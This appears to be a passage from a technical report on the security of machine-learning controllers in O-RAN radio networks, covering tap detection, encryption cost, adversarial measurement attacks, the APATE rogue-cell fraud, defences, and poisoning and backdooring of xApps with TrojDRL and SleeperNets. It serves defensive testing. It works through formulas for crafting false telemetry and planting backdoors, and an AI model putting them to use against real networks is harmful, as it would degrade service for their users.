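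Polarization reacts to smaller disturbances, but it also reacts to temperature, passing traffic and nearby machinery. A detector therefore has to learn what normal disturbance looks like. Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *ML-based State of Polarization Analysis to Detect Emerging Threats*, described the polarization by three numbers, *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub> and *S*<sub>3</sub>, and measured how far it moved each millisecond:

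*d* = √(Δ*S*<sub>1</sub>² + Δ*S*<sub>2</sub>² + Δ*S*<sub>3</sub>²)

The team converted each second of these values into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the polarization fluctuated at each frequency. One detector was trained on 900 seconds of normal spectra and flagged anything unlike them. A second had no training period and looked for outliers within a batch of data. The table shows how both detectors performed when the team bent a bare fibre and a rugged military cable in the laboratory.

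| Cable | Trained detector: taps caught | Trained detector: false alarms | Untrained detector: taps caught | Untrained detector: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fibre | 99.75% | 10.67% | 46.55% | 1.16% |
| Military cable | 99.83% | 2.00% | 92.00% | 0.47% |

On an ordinary indoor cable, where the team combined taps with vibrations, the trained detector caught 98 to 100 per cent of the taps, with a false alarm rate of 1.3 to 7 per cent.

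The detector judges every second separately, so a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would mean about 1,700 false alarms a day on one cable, and a rate of 10.67 per cent about 9,200. An operator would have to wait for many suspicious seconds in a row before sending anyone out. The detection rates are probably optimistic, because "normal" for the bare fibre and the military cable meant one steady artificial vibration, and the team tuned the detector separately for each cable and type of event, using a score that rewarded catching the attack. In earlier work, the same group classified events with 86.5 per cent accuracy on noisy data from a live network in Dublin, and later with just over 91 per cent on a broader dataset. Detectors that learn what is normal also have more general limits, which apply equally to false telemetry.

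Even a correct alarm from this system doesn't show where on the cable the tap is. An eavesdropper may also avoid bending the fibre by connecting to an unused port on an optical splitter, which Sadighi and colleagues say can draw off light without noticeable loss. But many modern long-distance receivers already track polarization to decode the signal, so monitoring those links needs no extra hardware. On those links, monitoring makes sense as a supplement to encryption, which protects the contents even if nobody notices the tap.

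### What encryption costs

In 2023, *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* noted that few researchers had studied the effect of securing O-RAN's open interfaces. Measurements now exist, and the delay from securing the interfaces is tiny for a controller like the six-cell one.

O-RAN requires operators to protect E2 with IPsec, a standard method of encrypting and authenticating packets between two machines. Perera, Mackay and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Safe O-RAN*, found that IPsec raised the average delay between two virtual machines from 125 to 290 microseconds. The extra 165 microseconds is less than 0.02 per cent of the controller's one-second cycle and about 4 per cent of the 3.9-millisecond median telemetry delay in the radio-sensing test described earlier.

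Inside a split base station, the added delay depends on the security protocol. Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication*, timed a control exchange between the central and distributed units. IPsec added about 120 microseconds, while DTLS, an alternative, added about 430. The choice of cipher affects processor load more than delay. In their benchmark, encrypting a gigabyte took about 0.2 seconds with a modern cipher (AES-GCM) and about 1.5 seconds with an older combination. Both teams used small testbeds, and delays may be larger on a heavily loaded network.

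Customers' traffic is a harder case because securing its whole path from phone to core network added 1 to 1.3 milliseconds to a round trip of 11 or 12 milliseconds. Few people would notice the extra delay, but it would use up all the time available to an industrial service that needs an answer within 1 millisecond.

An equipment manufacturer told Michaelides and colleagues that traditional 5G networks typically leave optional protections such as encryption off because of worries about bandwidth and bottlenecks. Networks with split base stations almost always use them, since their parts often sit at different sites and locks and fences can't protect the links between them. A European operator told the same team that most current radio networks are still traditional. The specification only recommends support for encryption on the link between the radio unit and the distributed unit. Someone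 assessing a controller should therefore ask for the settings of each link, and not accept the existence of a standard as proof that the link is encrypted.

An eavesdropper can also record encrypted telemetry now and wait for a quantum computer able to break the key exchange. Perera and colleagues tested a replacement key exchange designed to resist quantum attacks. It added 3 to 4.7 milliseconds to connection setup and no delay afterwards. Today's load figures will be of little use in 15 years, but a record of where people went may still be sensitive, so the replacement seems worth the small delay wherever telemetry identifies individual phones.

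### Giving each application only what it needs

Encrypting the links does not protect telemetry from readers with legitimate access, such as the consumer in the Y1 experiment or an xApp on the RIC. The RIC must authenticate each xApp before letting it use the shared database, and O-RAN supports permissions based on an application's role or on attributes such as its function. According to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, the weak points are overly permissive roles and the lack of any monitoring of how applications behave once installed.

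Removing a measurement from an application's permissions may not hide it, so the operator has to consider what someone could calculate from the remaining data. For example, Mayhoub and colleagues describe an xApp that looks for rogue base stations and works out a cell's load from the number of connected phones. The operator also has to track copies of the telemetry. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* describes proposals to pool telemetry from several operators and suppliers in shared stores, where the RIC's permissions would no longer apply.

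A more ambitious approach lets an xApp use measurements that it can't read. Lin, Bhargav and colleagues (2024), in *ZT-RIC*, encrypted them at the base station and kept them encrypted in the RIC's database. The first layer of a neural network multiplies the inputs *x* by a table of weights *W* and adds fixed numbers *b*:

*z* = *xW* + *b*

The scheme gives the xApp keys that reveal the product *xW* but not *x*. The rest of the network then runs normally on *z*. Other applications on the RIC see only encrypted data, so they can't collect training examples from it.

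In Lin and colleagues' prototype, an xApp that detects interference was up to 97.9 per cent accurate, with a round trip of 0.527 seconds. That is within O-RAN's one-second limit but would take up more than half of the six-cell controller's cycle, even with a small model of 2,123 parameters. The method also works only on whole numbers, which they kept between 0 and 255 because decryption slows sharply as numbers grow.

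The xApp can recover every measurement in *x* if *W* has at least as many independent columns as there are inputs. The tested model had 30 columns and 50 inputs, so one set of results generally isn't enough to determine the measurements, but a larger first layer could remove that protection.

### What the six-cell operator could withhold

Coarser or later data reveals less, but it can make control worse. *EnvelopeTC* (2026) reports that, in tests on a data network, lengthening the control interval from 50 to 200 milliseconds worsened link utilisation by 4.7 per cent and the completion time of the slowest transfers by 8.2 per cent. In *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (2026), longer delays also reduced performance, but the effect of coarser control steps varied. Of three learned routing methods, two did slightly better with finer steps and one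 did best with coarser steps. Neither paper tested a radio network, so the operator has to work out how much coarser or later data would affect control in its own network.

Suppose a video company reads the loads of all six cells over Y1 every second. The operator could instead send it 15-minute averages, 15 minutes late. The company would still learn that cell 4 is busy in the evening, but not when a particular download pauses. This wouldn't affect the controller, which reads the RIC's database rather than the Y1 feed. However, the video company could no longer adjust picture quality when a crowd suddenly arrives.

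If a monitoring xApp needs only cell loads, the operator could also stop it from reading individual signal reports. This wouldn't affect the controller either.

The controller may come from an outside supplier, and withholding data from it can waste capacity. It needs each phone's signal report to choose a destination, but it can work with temporary labels instead of subscribers' identities, provided that a label lasts through a handover. It could also receive rounded loads. If the operator rounds to the nearest 10 points, a reported 80 per cent could mean anything from 75 to 85. To be sure of staying within the 80 per cent target, the controller has to stop adding phones when the reported load reaches 80, which happens at a true load of 75. That wastes 5 of the 80 usable points in each cell, or 6.25 per cent. Rounding to the nearest 2 points would waste 1.25 per cent.

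Slower updates have a similar effect. If a cell's load can climb by 1 point a second during a surge, the controller needs a margin of 1 point with updates every second and 5 points with updates every five seconds. The extra 4 points per cell come to 5 per cent of the usable total. These losses matter only when the cells are nearly full, which is also when the operator most needs the controller.

Rounding the loads would hide very little, since a supplier that sees them to the nearest 10 points can still tell which cell is almost full. Restricting the data that leaves the RIC is better, and it lets the controller's own feed stay precise. If the operator still wants a slower feed, it can try one before committing to it, because the reporting period can be changed while the system is running. In *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G*, an xApp changed it from 100 to 20 to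 10 milliseconds this way.

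## Testing a working model with false measurements

Restricting who can read telemetry makes an attack harder to prepare, but some attackers will still get false values into the controller. An operator can attack its own controller in a replica of the network to learn in advance what those values would do.

### How a small change alters a decision

A trained model computes a score from its inputs and acts on it. Training adjusts the model to correctly score inputs like those in its training data, but doesn't directly limit how far the score can move when many inputs shift slightly at once, each in the direction that affects the score most. Ordinary measurement errors rarely line up this way, but an attacker can choose false measurements that do.

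The fast gradient sign method, published in 2014, is a simple way to calculate such a shift:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the list of true inputs and *x*′ is the altered list. The loss *J* measures how wrong the model's output is, given the correct answer *y* and the model's parameters *θ*, the numbers learned in training. The gradient ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J* is the rate at which the loss changes as each input increases. The sign function reduces each of these rates to +1 or −1, and *ε* is the size of the change to each input. So every input moves by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss.

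Suppose a very simple controller decides whether to move a phone to cell 4. It reads the strength of cell 4's signal, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the cell's load, *x*<sub>2</sub>, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It moves the phone if this score is above zero:

*s* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − 3*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.7

With a signal of 0.6 and a load of 0.7, the score is 1.2 − 2.1 + 0.7 = −0.2, so the phone correctly stays where it is. A common loss for the answer "stay" is *J* = ln(1 + e<sup>*s*</sup>). At *s* = −0.2, this loss rises by 0.45 for each unit of *s*. Multiplying 0.45 by the weights 2 and −3 gives a gradient of (0.90, −1.35), whose signs are +1 and −1. If *ε* is 0.05, the attacker raises the signal to 0.65 and lowers the load to 0.65. The score becomes 1.3 − 1.95 + 0.7 = 0.05, so an error of 0.05 in each input makes the controller move the phone.

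The attack moved the score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. With *n* inputs and weights of equal size *w*, the shift is *εnw*. Random errors of the same size partly cancel and typically move the score by about *ε*√*n* *w*, so a calculated attack moves it roughly √*n* times as far. This factor is about 8 for 60 inputs and 128 for an image of 128 by 128 points.

Real models aren't linear, but experiments show a similar pattern. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) attacked two versions of an xApp that detects radio interference. One version read spectrograms, which are images of a signal's frequencies over time, and the other read 60 KPM values. At an *ε* of 0.1, the spectrogram version's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to zero and the KPM version's from 97.9 to 3.7 per cent.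 The team found the spectrogram version easier to attack overall and attributed this to its larger number of inputs.

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming any change larger than *ε*. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated 5G signals in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023). Their xApp sorted signals into three classes with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Projected gradient descent cut that to zero at an *ε* of 0.04, while the single-step formula never pushed it much below 33 per cent, about the level of guessing. A model that withstands the single-step formula may therefore still fail against projected gradient descent.

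### Attacking through a substitute model

The formula requires the model's parameters. Most attackers won't have these, but they can calculate the changes on a substitute model instead. This often works because two models that make the same decisions tend to have similar boundaries between those decisions.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* tested how closely the copy has to match the target model. The researchers recorded 3,000 spectrograms along with an interference-detecting xApp's decisions, and trained five substitute models on them. The substitute that agreed with the xApp most often, 99.6 per cent of the time, had a different internal design. At an *ε* of 0.2, changes to the spectrograms calculated on that substitute cut the xApp's accuracy to 66.2 per cent, while changes calculated on a substitute with the same design as the xApp cut it to 5.8 per cent.

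Keeping a model's design secret therefore gives some protection, although an attacker who doesn't know the design can compensate by making larger changes to the measurements. At an *ε* of 0.5, attacks using the first substitute reduced accuracy to 22.1 per cent. Even those using a single-layer substitute, which matched only 62.3 per cent of the xApp's decisions, reduced it to 47.2 per cent.

An attacker can create useful examples instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a malicious xApp could alter values in the shared database and watch how the traffic-steering model responds, though the paper doesn't test this. Altering values should reveal more per example than passive collection, but it also leaves false records that somebody might notice.

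### Why network data restrict an attacker

Research on images usually keeps *ε* small so that a person can't see the change. That reason hardly applies to a controller, since nobody inspects its inputs every second. Chiejina and colleagues could see the difference in a spectrogram altered at an *ε* of 0.03, but the xApp processed it automatically. For telemetry, it is more useful to ask whether a real network could have produced the altered numbers.

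An attacker has to keep false measurements within possible values, such as 0 to 100 per cent for a load, by cutting off any part of a change that goes past those limits. This can make an attack fail. In one of the black-box study's tests, doubling *ε* from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the rate at which the attack produced its intended decision from 1.7 per cent to zero. The researchers think the cut-off was probably responsible.

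Other values are linked. A cell's throughput depends on how much radio capacity it uses and how good its signals are, and its number of phones changes only when phones arrive or leave. The gradient formula ignores these links, so it may produce measurements that show a cell with 100 busy phones and almost no load. But the links restrict an attacker only if something checks them, and an attacker who controls a whole base station can change all its linked values together.

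The third restriction is time, because an xApp's control loop takes at most a second. In the black-box study, calculating one change with the single-step formula took 1.4 seconds on one substitute and 4 seconds on another. At those speeds, 64.5 and 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms, respectively, would reach the xApp unaltered.

Attackers can avoid the delay with a universal perturbation, a single change *u* calculated in advance that alters the model's decision for most inputs:

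*f*(*x* + *u*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for most *x*

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's decision on input *x*. For a given *ε*, a universal perturbation is weaker than one tailored to each spectrogram. At *ε* = 0.2, the xApp was 89.2 per cent accurate under the universal perturbation calculated on the best substitute, compared with 66.2 per cent under tailored perturbations. But the attacker can add the universal perturbation to each new input without calculating a new one. The time limit therefore weakens the attack without preventing it, and it gives little protection to rApps, which may take minutes or hours to make a decision.

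### APATE: a cell that attracts phones

Operators sometimes share a network and pay each other for serving customers. A dishonest operator could earn more by making its cell look better than it is. In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich tested this fraud with an attack called APATE, short for "adversarial perturbation against traffic efficiency".

Four xApps worked together to steer phones between cells. The first collected telemetry and wrote it to the RIC's database. The second, scheduled to run every 10 milliseconds, looked for phones with unusual quality of service and sent a list of them to the third, the traffic-steering xApp. The traffic-steering xApp queried the fourth for a forecast of the quality each phone would get from each neighbouring cell. It then either moved the phone or left it where it was, based on the forecasts and the operator's policy.

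The attacker ran one cell, knew the network's traffic-steering method, and could change only its own cell's reports. It had no access to the forecasting model, so it trained a substitute model. It divided the forecasts into poor, average, good and excellent, then searched for altered reports that would move its cell's forecast into a higher category. The altered reports arrived through the normal channel, and the first xApp stored them like any others.

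The test linked a network simulator to open-source RIC software. The simulated network had six cells and 50 phones moving at random. The attack runs began with the phones in the same places as in the runs without an attack. The table shows the average number of phones in each cell.

| Cell | First arrangement: all honest | First arrangement: cell 5 dishonest | Second arrangement: all honest | Second arrangement: cells 1 and 5 dishonest |
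|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 14.01 | 14.31 | 6.82 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 3.83 | 11.04 | 8.45 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| 6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

In the table, the dishonest cell, cell 5, rose from 4.27 phones when it reported honestly to 10.61 when it did not, an increase of about 148 per cent. Aizikovich reports this as a "248.5% greater" allocation, but the new figure is 248.5 per cent *of* the old one. Nearly all of the extra phones came from cell 6, which lost 43 per cent of its phones, so an operator that watched only cell 5's other neighbours would have seen little change.

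The experiment covers only two starting arrangements of phones, so it's hard to say how much the gain would vary. It also counts phones without measuring the service they received, and some of the phones that moved to cell 5 may have had good connections there. The results show that the fraud can work in a simulator, but not how much customers would suffer. Aizikovich also built a detector for the fraud, called MARRS.

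### Missed interference and cells switched off

The black-box study came closer to measuring harm to users. Its interference-detecting xApp ran on a testbed with real radio signals, where a transmitter jammed the phone's uplink. The base station adapted its transmission settings to the conditions when the xApp detected jamming, and used fixed settings otherwise.

Under a universal perturbation, the xApp missed the jamming and the base station kept its fixed settings, so transmission errors rose and throughput fell. The study plots these results as curves but gives no figure for the loss. Perturbations tailored to each spectrogram did less harm because they often came too late to keep the xApp from making the right decision. In accuracy tests, attacks through a substitute model were nearly as effective as attacks with full knowledge of the model, and needed an *ε* only 0.09 higher.

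The study's second target was an rApp that saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. It reads how much of each cell's capacity is in use, and the researchers trained it on 40 days of data from a city's network. In each area, one coverage cell stayed on, and the rApp could switch two smaller capacity cells on or off. At an *ε* of 0.5, the most effective substitute produced the decision the attacker wanted in 68.8 per cent of attempts and some wrong decision in 90 per cent. At 0.1, the figures were 14.6 and 25.2 per cent.

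The researchers then ran the attack in a network emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two of the capacity cells at the busiest time. Phones using those cells moved to the coverage cell, which became overloaded, and the network's download rate dropped suddenly. The study shows this drop, too, only as a curve.

An *ε* of 0.5 is a large change. If the load inputs run from 0 to 1, as such inputs usually do, an attacker could report a cell at 90 per cent load as being at 40. The power-saving result is therefore best read as a warning about attackers who can rewrite telemetry freely, and it is much weaker evidence about errors too slight for anyone to notice.

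### A test plan for the six-cell controller

For a useful test, the tester decides in advance what the attacker can access, which changes the attacker may make, how to search for harmful changes, and how much lost service counts as failure. The operator can choose the attackers from its existing list of inputs and writers. The table gives three examples.

| Attacker | What the tester may change | What must remain true | How the tester searches |
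|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary phones in cell 4 | When each phone downloads, and how much | Every measurement is accurate | Try many timings in the simulator |
| Ten false phones in cell 2 | Those phones' signal reports | The reports stay within the valid range, and the tester changes no other input directly | Calculate changes on a substitute, then try them on the controller |
| A compromised base station serving cell 4 | Every number that cell 4 reports | Load, throughput and number of phones agree with one another and with neighbours' handover records | Calculate changes from the controller's own parameters |

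Giving the tester the controller's parameters is deliberately generous. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* describes such tests as exploring the upper limit of the damage. But the search may miss the worst case, so the operator should also try measurement changes calculated on a substitute model. If those succeed where the direct search failed, the controller model's gradient misled the search and the weakness remains.

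Each test has to run through many control cycles, because a wrong action by the controller changes the next second's measurements. The tester also needs to keep other applications from accessing the test recordings, since someone who can alter them could help a bad controller pass. Mayhoub and colleagues note that evasion can target the inputs used to evaluate a model as well as live ones.

The tester should count lost service because a wrong decision may do no harm. If false data makes the controller pick a phone's second-best cell, the user may notice nothing. Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, therefore designed their attack to crowd phones into a few cells. They measured the coverage rate, which is the data rate that all but the worst-served 5 per cent of phones receive. The damage is then

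*D* = (*S*<sub>honest</sub> − *S*<sub>attack</sub>) / *S*<sub>honest</sub>

where *S* is the coverage rate with honest or false inputs.

Their simulation had five arrangements of six cells and 50 phones. An xApp trained by reinforcement learning assigned the phones at the edges of cells. With unaltered inputs, its coverage rate was about 0.31 gigabits per second, 54 per cent higher than the roughly 0.2 achieved by a simple rule that connects each phone to the strongest signal. Changing the xApp's inputs by about 6 per cent of their range reduced its rate to 0.16, which makes *D* about 0.48. At that rate, the xApp served the worst-off phones less well than the simple rule did with unaltered inputs.

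In another test, the team simulated a jammer that distorted the phones' signal measurements. The coverage rate fell by up to 25 per cent, while the network's total capacity hardly changed. An operator that tracked only total capacity would have missed the attack.

Two comparisons are useful alongside each attack. Testing the model with random errors of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's calculation. Testing the simple rule against an equally determined attacker shows whether learning has made the network more fragile. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their simple rule only with random errors, so their results don't show whether it is safer.

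For the six-cell controller, the operator might require that no attack push more than one phone in 50 below a usable data rate for longer than five seconds. Choosing the limit before seeing the results matters more than its exact value.

### Adversarial training and distillation

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data, labelled with the correct answers. Distillation trains one model, the teacher, and then trains a second of the same size to reproduce its probabilities. The teacher converts its score *z*<sub>*i*</sub> for each class *i* into a probability:

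*P*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*</sup>

The sum covers all the classes. A high value of *T*, the "temperature", makes the probabilities more even, so the second model learns how close each decision was as well as which class was most probable. The aim is a model whose gradient is less useful to an attacker.

Two studies that share a senior researcher reached opposite conclusions about whether distillation or adversarial training is the better defence. In the 2024 study by Chiejina and colleagues, distillation kept accuracy under attack at up to 96 per cent for spectrograms and 98.3 per cent for KPMs, and restored throughput to nearly its normal level. Adversarial training helped much less. In the 2025 black-box study, adversarial training was generally the stronger defence, but the attack defeated both.

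Differences in the set-ups probably explain much of this. Chiejina and colleagues trained on altered examples with an *ε* of 0.02 but tested attacks up to 0.1. The later study trained on seven values of *ε*, from 0.02 to 0.5. It also used a substitute model to create its attacks, and a substitute has a usable gradient of its own even if distillation has weakened the original's. The high accuracy figures from 2024 therefore show that distillation stopped particular attacks, but an operator shouldn't assume it will stop others.

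The black-box study counted an attack as successful once the xApp was no more accurate than a coin toss. Distillation raised the average input change needed for a successful attack by 0.05, and adversarial training raised it by 0.16, to 0.35. Adversarial training had an advantage because the defenders generated their examples with the same substitute model design as the attacker. It might do worse against an unfamiliar attack, since *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that a model can overfit to the attacks it trained on.

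Balakrishnan and colleagues tested adversarial training and a second method against their simulated jammer. The second method penalises a model during training if a small input change alters its preferred action. Both improved the coverage rate by about 15 per cent over the undefended controller. At the highest noise levels, adversarial training no longer helped, but the penalty method kept working.

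### Certified bounds

Tests can find a harmful change but can't prove that none exists. A certified bound does prove it, within a stated distance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on language models, sets out a method called randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. The smoothed model *g* adds random noise *ξ* to the input many times and takes the decision that the original model *f* makes most often:

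*g*(*x*) = the decision *c* that maximises Pr(*f*(*x* + *ξ*) = *c*)

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If there are two possible decisions and the more frequent one has probability *p*, the smoothed decision can't change within a distance of

*R* = *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts the probability into a number of standard deviations.

In the two-input controller, for example, noise with *σ* = 0.1 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2² + 3²) = 0.36. The score of −0.2 then stays below zero about 71 per cent of the time, so *R* is 0.055. The earlier attack moved both inputs by 0.05, a combined distance of 0.071, so the guarantee does not cover it.

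Guarantees of this size cover only small errors. Reporting a 90 per cent load as 30 per cent changes the input by 0.6. Even if 99 per cent of the noisy copies agreed, a guarantee covering that change would require noise with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, which would hide most of what the controller needs to know. The guarantee also means only that the decision will stay the same, and that decision may have been wrong from the start.

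A controller makes a series of decisions, so researchers have extended smoothing to guarantee a minimum total score for a reinforcement-learning program. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reports that this guaranteed score is significantly lower than what the same program can achieve without noise, which hinders practical use. The paper proposes a training method to narrow the gap for programs that choose from a fixed list of actions, as the six-cell controller does when it picks a cell. None of the O-RAN experiments described here tested certified bounds.

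### What the defences cost

Adversarial training and distillation add computation during training but none when the controller makes a decision. In the black-box study, adversarial training increased the number of examples from 1,500 to 12,000, so each pass through the data took roughly eight times as much computation. Distillation requires training two models instead of one.

Smoothing adds computation to every decision because the model must run on many noisy copies of the input. Chiejina and colleagues measured 2.35 milliseconds for one run of their KPM model, so running it on 100 copies one after another would take about a quarter of a second. That fits within the six-cell controller's cycle. Their spectrogram model took 44 milliseconds per run, so 100 copies would take 4.4 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware.

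Direct measurements of energy use are scarce. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* provides some, but for a defence against poisoning. The defence divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. The tests used desktop computers and a standard set of small photographs. Increasing the number of parts from 15 to 500 reduced accuracy from about 80 per cent to about 50 per cent and increased energy use by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10 per cent.

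These figures show that a stronger setting can use more energy and also make the model worse at its ordinary task, but they don't measure how much energy adversarial training, distillation or smoothing would use in a network. An operator should therefore measure energy use and accuracy on unmanipulated data whenever it tests a defence, especially if it retrains the controller often.

### Do laboratory tests overstate the danger?

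Sceptics can fairly object that researchers make these attacks too easy. Chiejina and colleagues gave their malicious xApp full knowledge of its target and permission to rewrite the database. They also chose strong jamming signals so that failing to detect them would clearly harm the network. APATE used only 50 phones that moved at random, whereas real crowds follow roads and timetables.

Research platforms may also be easier to break into than commercial ones. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* cites tests which found that open-source policy servers often didn't support standard encryption and authorisation. Dayaratne and colleagues justify their attacker's access partly by citing an O-RAN security study that mentions databases without authentication or authorisation. O-RAN now requires both, so a commercial RIC that complies should be harder to attack this way.

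Some of the attacks need much less access. APATE's attacker already owns a cell and reports through its normal connection. The jammer in the Intel simulation by Balakrishnan and colleagues does not access the RIC. Distorting the measurements of 10 of the 50 phones cut the coverage rate by 15 per cent, and distorting those of 20 cut it by 22 per cent. In a separate test at a lower attack strength, an attacker with full knowledge of the controller caused a 13 per cent drop, and one using a substitute controller with random parameters still caused a drop of about 10 per cent. The simulation also gave the jammer an unrealistic advantage by letting it choose a separate error for each phone and cell, while a real transmitter affects every phone nearby.

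Laboratory tests can also understate the danger. Researchers usually limit how much they change each measurement and try only a few search methods, while a real attacker can send any value the network accepts.

The objection is a good reason to distrust the percentages, since neither APATE's 148 per cent gain nor the 48 per cent loss of coverage predicts what would happen in another network. It is a weaker reason to assume that a controller is safe, because the same kind of weakness appeared in several models, with both real and simulated radio signals. The six-cell operator could start with the 40 ordinary phones and the ten false ones, since neither attack requires access to the RIC. Restricting access to the database won't fix a controller that fails those tests.

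## Checking training data, models and third-party applications

Tests with false measurements show how a controller responds to bad inputs, but not whether somebody tampered with its training data or model before the operator installed it.

### How poisoned records shift a decision

Suppose that the six-cell controller learns from past records how fast downloads run in each cell. At 85 per cent load, phones in cell 4 really average 4 megabits per second, but an attacker adds records that show 20. If false records make up a share *q* of the records for cell 4 at that load, the model learns an average of

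*v* = (1 − *q*) × 4 + *q* × 20

Cell 3 offers 6 megabits per second, so the controller should send phones there. Once *q* passes 12.5 per cent, *v* exceeds 6 and the controller sends them to cell 4 instead. If the operator rejected any record above 10 megabits per second, the attacker would need to manipulate a third of the records.

If records for one cell at one load make up 1 per cent of the training data, falsifying an eighth of them alters only 0.125 per cent of the total. Rare conditions, such as a stadium emptying, therefore take the fewest false records to misrepresent.

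The usual accuracy test can miss poisoned training data. Developers train the model on some of their records and check its predictions against the rest. If the false records are spread through both sets, a poisoned model can score well by predicting false values. The operator needs some test records from a source the attacker couldn't write to, such as measurements its own staff collected.

Cleaning the data also doesn't protect against someone who alters the finished model file. It doesn't help either when several parties train a shared model and one of them submits a poisoned update, which is another attack route that *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* lists.

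### Retraining on live telemetry

Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Poison an xApp* that O-RAN requires developers to train a model offline before deployment and limits later online training to fine-tuning. This rule prevents untrained controllers from being tested on customers, but it doesn't protect the data used to train the next version. An operator that retrains to keep up with new buildings and phones collects more telemetry each time, and everyone who can write to that telemetry gets another chance to poison it. A false report that does no immediate harm may still distort a model trained on it later. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) notes that tampered measurements can affect xApps and rApps during training as well as in live use.

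Mayhoub and colleagues give the example of a botnet, a large group of hijacked phones, that sends false measurements to poison the data. They cite a proposed defence in which one xApp rates the risk each phone poses, another looks for misbehaviour, and an rApp manages the response.

The controller's decisions affect how long an error lasts. If false records make cell 4 look better than it is, the controller sends phones there and collects accurate records that gradually correct the mistake, unless the attacker keeps falsifying them. If they make the cell look worse, the controller avoids it and collects few records that could correct the mistake.

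A malicious rApp could exploit this loop by misreporting the results of its own policies. Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, argues that the slower RIC's model could then settle on poor policies and keep producing them after the operator removes the rApp. Riggio presents this as a scenario and doesn't measure it, but it is still a good reason to keep dated copies of models and training data, so that the operator can return to a version from before the attack. Before a retrained model goes live, the operator can compare its decisions with those of the previous model. The operator should also compare them with those of a much older model, since a slow shift might pass every monthly comparison.

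### How a controller learns a backdoor

A reinforcement-learning controller learns to favour the actions that earn the highest scores over time. An attacker can plant a backdoor by inserting a trigger, a chosen pattern of measurements, into part of the training data and changing the scores to reward a harmful action whenever the trigger is present.

An attack called TrojDRL uses a fixed bonus *b*. When the trigger is present, it adds *b* to the score for the attacker's target action *t* and subtracts *b* from the score for any other action. Let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the total score that action *a* would honestly earn in condition *s*. For a single decision, the controller learns to choose *t* over the best action *a*\* if

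*V*(*s*, *t*) + *b* > *V*(*s*, *a*\*) − *b*, or 2*b* > *V*(*s*, *a*\*) − *V*(*s*, *t*)

Suppose the target action, sending every phone to cell 1, earns 5 points less than the best choice. A bonus of 3 is enough to plant the backdoor, but 2 isn't. The scores are unaltered when the trigger is absent, so the controller still learns to balance loads properly.

A fixed bonus fails when the target action would otherwise score too poorly. *SleeperNets* (2024) presents an attack in which the attacker waits until a training run has finished, sees what each action eventually earned, and adjusts the scores accordingly. In the paper's own tests, the attack succeeded after altering less than 0.05 per cent of the data.

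The training software can also be the source of the backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes tampering with the component that stores a controller's experience during training, so that it slightly alters the scores. Every model trained or retrained with that component acquires the backdoor, even if the developer uses clean data or changes the model's design.

### The poisoned xApp experiment

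Lacava and colleagues tried TrojDRL and SleeperNets on an xApp that divides a base station's 50 blocks of radio capacity among three groups of customers, called slices. The slices are broadband users, machines that send small amounts of data, and services that need fast responses. The xApp's score depended on the ratio of blocks granted to blocks requested. The team trained the xApp on about 35.5 million observations from 73 hours of measurements on an emulated network.

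The attacker in this experiment was the xApp's supplier, who had full control over training. The target action gave the broadband slice only 3 blocks, the smallest amount available. One trigger combined a count of connected phones with a reading of a phone's spare transmission power, both within their normal ranges. The other used impossible values, such as a negative throughput. The table shows how often each trigger produced the target action with SleeperNets.

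| Share of observations altered | Success with values in the normal range | Success with impossible values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

TrojDRL's success rate stayed below 1 per cent throughout. SleeperNets needed more than ten times the share of data it needed in its original tests. Lacava and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the task. This xApp had 21 possible actions, compared with five in the simpler setting they cite.

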